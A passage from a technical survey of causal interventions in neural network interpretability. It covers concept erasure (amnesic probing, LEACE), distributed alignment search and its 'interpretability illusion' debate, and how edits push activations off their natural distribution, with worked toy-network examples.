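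Amnesic probing originally removed a property from a model's representations by repeatedly training a classifier to predict it and deleting the direction the classifier used. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared this method with LEACE on BERT. Removing grammatical dependency labels with the older method took 779 projections and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%. The same number of random projections lowered it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used those labels. LEACE needed 41 projections and lowered accuracy to 87%, while 41 random projections left it at 94%. Adding the correct labels back after LEACE raised accuracy to 97%, which suggests that LEACE had removed little else that the task required.

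After LEACE, a linear probe still predicted the labels with 14.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 11.4% from always guessing the most common label. This may be because LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily for new data, an explanation given in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026).

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied concept scrubbing to a six-layer transformer trained to translate English into Japanese or convert it into logical forms. They tested it on sentence structures absent from its training data. They found a subnetwork that translated one such structure correctly 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the whole model. For this structure, scrubbing phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero on both tasks, but scrubbing grammatical dependencies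 did so only for logical forms. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on a method that doesn't use syntax. But the remaining accuracy could also come from syntactic information encoded nonlinearly, which linear scrubbing can leave in place.

Nonlinear erasers try to close this gap. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear dependencies gradually, track how much useful information is lost, and report a better trade-off than earlier methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) cautions that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no eraser can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

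Choosing a complete set of sites is hard partly because other information can imply the variable. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that when a concept correlates with the task, preserving the information the task needs may also leave the concept predictable. For example, a representation of the word "the" implies that the word is an article, so erasing every trace of its part of speech would require erasing the word itself.

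Setting the variable to a new value may therefore be a better test than erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the two approaches by how completely they change the target variable and how well they preserve other variables. Every method involved a tradeoff between these goals, but setting a new value tended to be more complete and more reliable overall than erasing the old one, even when the two methods were otherwise nearly identical.

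## Learning which subspace to edit

To set a variable to a new value, the experimenter has to know which part of an activation encodes it. Swapping the whole activation also changes everything else stored there, and later layers may not use the direction a probe finds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which directions to swap from how swapping them affects the output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce the method with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°:

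h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the experimenter runs it on (0, 1) and tries to change x₁ to 1 by swapping in h₁ from a run on (1, 1). The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The swap failed because x₁ affects both h₁ and h₂, and the swap changed only h₁, not because a later component compensated for the edit. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first of these produces "true".

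### Training a rotation

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS finds it by gradient descent. The training target comes from a hypothesised algorithm. Geiger and colleagues used a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results.

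Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (A, B, C, D). The answer to both is "true". If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes the value of "first pair equal" from the source, it compares an unequal pair with an equal one and answers "false", which is the counterfactual label. Swapping the whole activation would give the source's answer, "true", so the rotation has to separate one pair's equality from the other's.

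Training goes as follows:

1. Choose a site, a variable in the algorithm and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Draw a base input and a source input, and compute the counterfactual label with the algorithm.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations at the site.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run normally.
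5. Adjust the rotation to make the counterfactual label more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with new pairs.

If R is the rotation matrix, Rᵀ its inverse, and P a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edited activation is

h_edited = Rᵀ[(I − P) R h_base + P R h_source]

For a single direction v of length 1, this reduces to

h_edited = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

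The loss is the cross-entropy between the edited network's output and the counterfactual label y*, summed over pairs of inputs:

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base input, h_edited)

Researchers usually report the result as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual label. An IIA of 100% means that the network's output matched the algorithm's on every swap tested.

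On the equality task, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. Without a rotation, the best result from swapping groups of individual neurons was 73%. In the third layer DAS did no better than chance. (These are results on the training swaps, from the best of three runs.)

They also obtained 100% IIA with BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The variable was whether the first word implies the second. But when they trained a second rotation inside the learned subspace, the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The swap had moved both words, which carried the relation along. The same check on the equality network scored at chance, so that network, unlike BERT, does seem to store the relation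 itself, and IIA alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Learning the number of dimensions

In DAS, the experimenter chooses k, the size of the subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keeping the best. This is slow in a large model, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

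Boundless DAS, the method of *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable, this is essentially

mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

where b is a learned boundary. Coordinates well below the boundary come almost entirely from the source run, and those well above it from the base run. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundary, and for the final evaluation each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

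The experiment used Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 dimensions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| Variable in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
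|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

Each row gives the highest IIA across many layers and token positions, which inflates every score. Still, the gap between the first two algorithms and the other two is large. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the activation space.

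The stronger evidence comes from applying a learned rotation to new prompts. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well on $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of 95%. Rotations trained on yes-or-no answers still reached 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False", but they failed in the last few layers at the final token. Near the output, the learned subspace apparently encoded the answer words as well as the comparison. Changing the answer format is therefore an easy way to find edits that write the answer directly, a problem that also affected the repeated edits in Othello.

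### Training through compensation

DAS computes its loss from the final output, after the later layers have processed the swap. If those layers undo a swap along one direction, the loss stays high and training moves to another direction. Training therefore selects edits that still change the output as intended after later layers compensate. It doesn't stop those layers from compensating, and IIA doesn't measure how much they do.

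The toy network with a corrector shows what this selection can lead to. In terms of the unedited copy u and the edited activation h, its output is

y = 0.24u + 0.76h

On the input s = +1, u is +1, so training h's value v to make the output −1 means solving 0.76v + 0.24 = −1. The solution, v ≈ −1.63, is outside h's natural range, like the single tuned push described earlier. The corrector's output c rises to 2.11, compared with 1.6 after an ordinary swap to −1. The trained edit works only because it is large enough to overcome this correction.

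DAS can't choose v freely, because it swaps in values from real runs. At h alone, the only value it can take from a run on s = −1 is −1, and the output is −0.52 however long the training lasts. To do better, it needs another direction, and here that requires a site that includes both u and h. Two directions then give exactly the right output:

| Edit on s = +1 | u | h | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
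| Swap h | +1 | −1 | +1.6 | −0.52 |
| Train the value of h | +1 | −1.63 | +2.11 | −1 |
| Swap along (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Swap along (0.30, 0.95) | +0.24 | −1.39 | +1.31 | −1 |

Each pair in brackets gives a direction's weights on u and h. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71) reproduces a clean run on s = −1, so the corrector has nothing to correct. Swapping along (0.30, 0.95) leaves the corrector active and moves h to −1.39. The value along that direction matches a real run, as DAS guarantees, but the resulting values of u and h don't occur together in any real run.

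The output can't tell the experimenter which of these directions training has found, since both give −1 here and +1 for the opposite swap. Holding the corrector at zero can. The output stays at −1 for (0.71, 0.71) but goes to −1.39 for (0.30, 0.95). Combining a learned swap with freezing in this way measures the compensation that IIA leaves out. (Another option is to add a term to the loss that penalises unnatural internal states, called a counterfactual latent loss.)

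### One subspace across several sites

Treating u and h as one long activation is a general way to apply DAS to several sites, but the full rotation matrix grows quickly as sites are added. Sixteen token positions in GPT-2 Small, with 768 numbers each, give an activation of 12,288 numbers. A full rotation matrix for it would have about 151 million entries, while a single direction needs only 12,288.

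In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a direction to edit whether GPT-2 Small represents the repeated name in its name task as coming first or second in the sentence. Swapping this variable should make the model give the repeated name instead of the correct one. At the last token, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%. A direction trained across the 16 preceding tokens one layer earlier reached 3%. They conclude that the earlier tokens don't store the variable in a distributed form, but a search limited to one direction could miss a more complicated encoding.

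Combining attention heads worked better. Each head in layer 8 had an IIA of roughly zero on its own, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. When Wu and colleagues added the heads one at a time in order of importance, IIA kept rising until all of them were included. This suggests that the heads carry the variable jointly, which is the case multi-site edits are designed for. However, a head that moves the answer halfway towards the other name scores the same as one that does nothing, so a head with an IIA near zero may still contribute.

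### Swaps that create their own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, to whom Wu and colleagues were replying, had warned of a different danger, that a learned swap may produce the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. A hidden pathway is downstream computation that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. An edit that gives the predicted output only because of a hidden pathway is a wrong-mechanism success.

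Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how easily one can arise. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping in the source value of h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

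Next, we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points equally along h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. The swap splits the change evenly between the two units and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer, but h₃ still holds the old value. The swap used the information in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h₂, which was dormant.

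In GPT-2 Small, the hidden activations of an MLP layer have 3,072 dimensions, but the layer's output has only 768. Changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything later, though the activations in that subspace may still differ between prompts.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the same name-position variable, at the last token, in two places: the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. For each learned direction, they removed the disconnected part and repeated the swap with the rest. They also swapped the whole activation. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference, and above that it prefers the wrong name on average.

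| Swap | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps give similar results. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part that later layers can't read, and swapping everything makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to represent the variable.

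The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training ones, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain these results. An alternative explanation is that the MLP contains two useful subspaces that normally cancel each other, and the learned swap changes only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the misleading direction can exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all such MLPs took part in the task.

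They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where every earlier update to that token position has to pass through the edited site. But their check there is somewhat weaker. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later head, so they counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the queries of the three name movers.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to calling these cases illusions and consider them discoveries about how the network's representations are arranged. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part.

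To support this, they apply the test to h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network. The part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the right answer.

This counterexample is weaker than it seems. The swap formula is for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to weaken the swap further, but rescaling restores the full output of 5. The same happens with the misleading direction. The network's single output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so after rescaling, the remaining part is the same whichever direction the experimenter starts from. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in an MLP with 768 outputs.

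Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model experiments are more serious. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A percentage change in preference can also mislead, since lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the preference with no practical effect. The effect in GPT-2 was larger, because the correct name's logit was on average about 3.5 above the wrong one's, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size would reverse the answer.

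Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions in the larger GPT-2 XL to replace one fact with another, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction can overfit, and that it tests only an algorithm that returns the source's answer. But swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, so the experiment still shows that changing a fact by editing an MLP is poor evidence that the layer stores it.

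The two groups agree on most of the measurements, including that the residual stream is the better site for this variable. They disagree partly about which units an explanation should keep separate. Makelov and colleagues concede that a suitable rotation of the three-unit network turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. But in a transformer, such a rotation would mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. Anyone who wants to know what the layer 8 MLP does in an ordinary run therefore has good reason to reject the learned direction. The direction is still useful evidence of what the network could do when edited, and tests on networks with deliberately planted pathways can show how often DAS confuses this with what the network ordinarily does.

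### When the map can be nonlinear

A rotation can find only variables encoded in linear subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS that allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation. This could find variables that a rotation misses, but it also lets training choose from a much larger set of functions.

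Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
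- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

All of these conditions are plausible for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly satisfies the second. The third may fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The freedom comes from the states that the swap creates. Without a swap, an invertible function has to return each natural activation unchanged. But a swap usually combines coordinates that no single input produces together, and the function can map each such combination to any unused activation. Since the activations identify the base and source inputs, the function can in effect act as a lookup table, mapping each combination to an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The match then doesn't depend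 on how the network itself solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear functions, using invertible neural networks. On the equality task, rotations worked in the early layers and failed in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the nonlinear functions, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 100% in every layer, and it was above 80% even in a network with random weights.

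Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task. IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex function gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. On the equality task, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity. They attribute this to the function being too small.

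The obvious response is to restrict DAS to rotations, and the Pythia results offer some support for this. Rotations approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But a network may not encode the variable of interest linearly. Rotations also have some of the same freedom as nonlinear maps. Geiger and colleagues raised IIA in a random network by making its hidden layer far wider than its input, and the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in a random MLP were linear.

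Another response is to require that the match generalise. Sutter and colleagues describe the function in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations. Testing on ordinary held-out examples is not strict enough, since the trained functions did well on those. *Interpretability at Scale* used a stricter test for rotations. In a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size, the best IIA was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That accuracy fell to zero on changed prompts and on a second random model.

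Probes pose a similar problem because they can also become powerful enough to find almost anything. Researchers tried limiting a probe's capacity to memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on one solution. Even a well-chosen limit wouldn't make the algorithm unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this by matching many different algorithms to the same network.

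## Off-distribution states and when they do harm

Several of the edits described so far leave the network in an off-distribution state, one that no natural input produces. In the simplest case, a single value is outside its usual range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. The tuned push that took h to −1.63 in the toy network is a milder example.

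A state can also be off-distribution when each value in it is ordinary but the combination is not, so checking each value against its usual range would not reveal this. Editing h alone in the toy network produces such a state. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) showed that a language model can have such states too. They deliberately built in pathways where only the combination of neuron values is unnatural.

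### Why swaps produce unnatural combinations

Grant and colleagues use a disc to show how combining coordinates from two real runs can produce an activation outside the natural distribution. Suppose a site has two coordinates, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. The source run gives (r, 0) and the clean run gives (0, r). Replacing the clean run's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the disc's edge.

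That is the worst case. About 9% of random swaps leave the disc if natural activations are spread evenly over it, but almost all do if the activations lie on the rim. Adding dimensions doesn't make the worst case for a single swap any worse, because the clean run and the source run each contribute a piece no longer than r. But an activation pieced together from m different runs can lie as far as r√m from the center, so swapping several variables from different sources is riskier.

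Grant and colleagues prove that swaps are always safe only when the natural activations include every combination of the values their coordinates take. Among convex shapes (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only a box aligned with the coordinates meets this condition. A learned rotation can align the coordinates with a tilted box, but it can't help with a disc, which has the same shape in every rotation.

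### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two classes' average activations. They tested it on 100 contexts, at four token positions in each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuilds it. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
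- For Boundless DAS, they took 1,000 edited activations from the price-range experiment with Alpaca.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Two samples of natural activations never match exactly, so they subtracted the distance between natural samples as a baseline. All three methods moved activations away from the natural distribution. The sparse autoencoder did so even though nobody had tried to change a variable.

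Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of activations. In the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were at a distance of 6.91 from real activations, while two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart.

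Some edits keep activations much closer to the clean ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used three kinds of edit to find where the model Gemma 3 stores its confidence in an answer. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the clean lengths. This range of lengths fits the natural variation between prompts, where the middle 90% of ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine result is less reassuring than the study suggests, because the middle 90% of natural similarities lay between 0.997 and 1.000. An edited activation with a similarity of 0.991 would be further from the clean activation than most natural activations are from each other.

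As a control, the study also made edits at the next token position. These moved activations about as far as the edits at the first position but had a very different effect on the stated confidence. General disruption therefore doesn't explain the result, though a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

### Divergence that does no harm

Distance alone doesn't make an edit misleading, because later layers may ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues formalise this with the behavioural null-space. For a function ψ, which may be one layer or the whole rest of the network, and a set of activations X, it contains every change v for which

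ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

In an example from their talk on the paper, the next layer multiplies a two-number activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation leaves both outputs unchanged however unusual the new activation is, because 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. Another example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing its input from −1 to −5 doesn't affect anything after it.

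Unnatural combinations can be harmless too. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of a value b, which is usually about 1 in short sentences and 3 in long ones. Swapping b from a short sentence into a long one creates a combination that no natural input produces, but the sign stays positive, so the layer's output is unchanged.

Grant and colleagues base a rough test on this definition. The experimenter takes the natural activations closest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and finds the part of the edited activation that lies off this surface. If the divergence is harmless, adding that part to other natural activations should leave the output unchanged. The result covers only the activations tried, and the test assumes that a flat surface approximates the natural activations well in that region.

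### A unit that no natural input activates

Divergence can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which this happens. It has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The circuit answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Class A averages (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and class B averages (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference edit from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

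| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

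The same edit vector produces the answer A on both inputs, so an experimenter who counted only answers would record two successes. The edit is harmful on the first input because the entire score comes from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural activations, making this a wrong-mechanism success. The second edited activation is also off-distribution, since no natural activation has a value of 0.5 anywhere. But the edit is harmless there because it gives the hidden units exactly the values they have in the first natural case of class A, so anything that depends only on these units will behave normally.

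Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the region between the natural activations of class A. In the first case, this sets unit 3 to zero and reverses the flip, which they take to confirm that the flip depended on the divergence. This check is weaker than it seems, because both edited activations project to the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the answer is B. Projection therefore also reverses the flip that worked through a normal unit. The check fails here because the average of two natural activations need not be natural.

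A hidden pathway need not contain a silent unit. In another of their examples, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The clean activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Swapping in only the source's h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output is −1, exactly the source's answer. The values that normally determine the output, h₃ and h₄, haven't changed. Grant and colleagues think such precise cancellation is unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation is more plausible, given the counterweights that researchers have found in language models.

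### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit can look clean in every test and still have a side effect elsewhere, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number v that comes from the context. The three scores are now

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1

and the highest score wins, with ties going to A. For the first edited case, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The circuit answers A, as intended, as long as v is at most 0.75. Above that it answers C. On natural inputs unit 3 is zero, so C can't win until v exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this limit at 1, but their weights imply 1.25.) At v = 0.9, for example, the edit produces an answer that neither the original class nor the intended one would give.

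Ruling out such effects would mean testing every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters at least report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their edits in varied contexts.

### Harm depends on the claim

The first edited case in the circuit is good evidence that unit 3 can produce the answer A. It is misleading only if the question is how the circuit normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found *a* computational pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. A hidden pathway is compatible with the first claim but undermines the second.

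Whether an edit does harm also depends on how detailed the claim is. In the matrix example, adding (1, 1) doesn't change the layer's outputs, so it is harmless to a claim about what the layer computes as a whole. But it does change the individual products inside the sum, by +1 and −1 in the first row, so it is harmful to a claim about what each connection contributes.

Whether compensation is an artefact also depends on the research question. In the toy network, only an edit can trigger the corrector. Its activity is the result for a researcher studying how the network responds to damage, but a researcher who wants to know how the network normally gets from s to its output should treat it as an artefact.

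A list of harmless divergences can't be complete because, as Grant and colleagues point out, changing what a claim allows also changes which divergences are harmless to it. They acknowledge having no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

A learned edit can include naturalness in its training objective. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work, needs an example of what a successful edit should look like. If the edited activation should carry the value a for one variable and b for another, the experimenter collects natural activations with those values and averages them. This average is the target, h_CL. The loss is small when the edited activation ĥ is close to the target and points in the same direction:

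L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

and the total training loss adds this, with a weight ε, to the usual DAS loss:

L_total = ε L_CL + L_DAS

In the toy network, the extra term would determine which direction to use when more than one gives the right output. When s changes from +1 to −1, the target is u = −1 and h = −1. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71) reaches it exactly. Swapping along (0.30, 0.95) also gives the right output, but the result is at a squared distance of about 1.7 from the target.

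Grant and colleagues first added the loss to the Boundless DAS experiment. With small weights ε, the earth mover's distance fell but interchange intervention accuracy did not. The original dataset contained few prompts with the exact values needed for the targets, so the researchers had to generate a matching prompt for each swap.

They then tested a modified version that applies only to the subspaces DAS has identified as causal. The activations were artificial, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, and a small network sorted them into ten classes laid out on a grid. Training with the modified loss alone, without the behavioural loss, gave the following results along the two meaningful dimensions, on swaps involving held-out classes:

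| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

So edits can be much more natural without losing accuracy, at least when accuracy is already near its limit. To test whether this was useful in practice, Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, then trained a network and an alignment on one group and tested the alignment on the other. Alignments trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in distance was associated with about 3.4 points lower accuracy on the other group, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But these runs used three combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the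 losses.

Averaging activations to form the target can fail, as in the ReLU circuit. If the hypothesised algorithm distinguishes only between A and B, the target for class A is the average of its two cases, which the circuit classifies as B. Training edits towards this target would move them into a gap between natural activations. The loss also uses the hypothesis to choose which activations to average, so it can't independently test the hypothesis.

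Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active after divergence is reduced. Their loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small remaining difference may be the part that matters. Consistent with this, Liu and Chen found that distance at the edited site poorly predicts which successful edits depend on a hidden pathway.

### Projecting edits onto learned activations

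Another approach is to make the edit first and repair the activation afterwards. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model for this, the kind of model that image generators use to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Theirs generates activations. They trained it on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. To repair an edited activation x, they mix it with random noise ε,

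z = (1 − t)x + tε

with t = 0.5, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the broad meaning of x while losing details that real activations don't have. A larger t allows more correction but preserves less of the edit.

Luo and colleagues applied this repair after edits that push a model towards positive sentiment, 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, or personas such as an evil one. Without repair, strong pushes make the model's text repetitive or incoherent. According to a language model grader, text produced with repair showed more of the intended concept at the same fluency. In the sentiment test, repair helped most when the added vector was longer than the average activation.

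The repair introduces error even on unedited activations, raising the Llama model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. Activations generated from pure noise had a Fréchet distance of 5.93 from real ones, which is closer to the autoencoder's 6.91 than to the 2.60 between real samples.

More importantly for interpretability, the diffusion model processes one token at a time and isn't conditioned on the prompt, so it can't detect a mismatch between tokens. In the toy network, h = −1 is a natural value at the current token, so a projection based only on this token should leave it unchanged. The corrector would still read u = +1 at the earlier token and compensate. Luo and colleagues list both limits and suggest modelling several tokens together and conditioning on the clean activation. But a model that took account of the whole prompt might restore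 the old value because the edited one doesn't fit, in which case the experimenter would have added another source of compensation.

When a variable has a known order, such as days of the week, researchers can fit the set of natural activations more directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve or along a straight line between two days.

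Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop. Near the middle of some straight paths, in this task and others like it, unrelated words became more probable than any single relevant answer. Both paths start and end at the same averages, so the choice between them affects only edits that stop partway.

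A partial edit can produce the right answer on average and still be unnatural. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) edited activations from which a language model predicts numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. Using the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 to move the centre of the predictions to 500 made them spread out far more than they naturally would. Following the curve of natural activations instead kept the spread close to its original value.

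### The characteristic risk of each remedy

No study has compared freezing, repeated edits and learned subspaces by how far each takes the same network from its natural states. The analysis here is based on the definitions above and uses numbers from the toy network. Every row starts from s = +1, and the goal is to produce the output for s = −1. In a natural run, u, h and h + c all equal s, and the corrector's output c is zero.

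| Edit | u | h | c | h + c before any second edit | h + c finally | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap h, freeze the corrector | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
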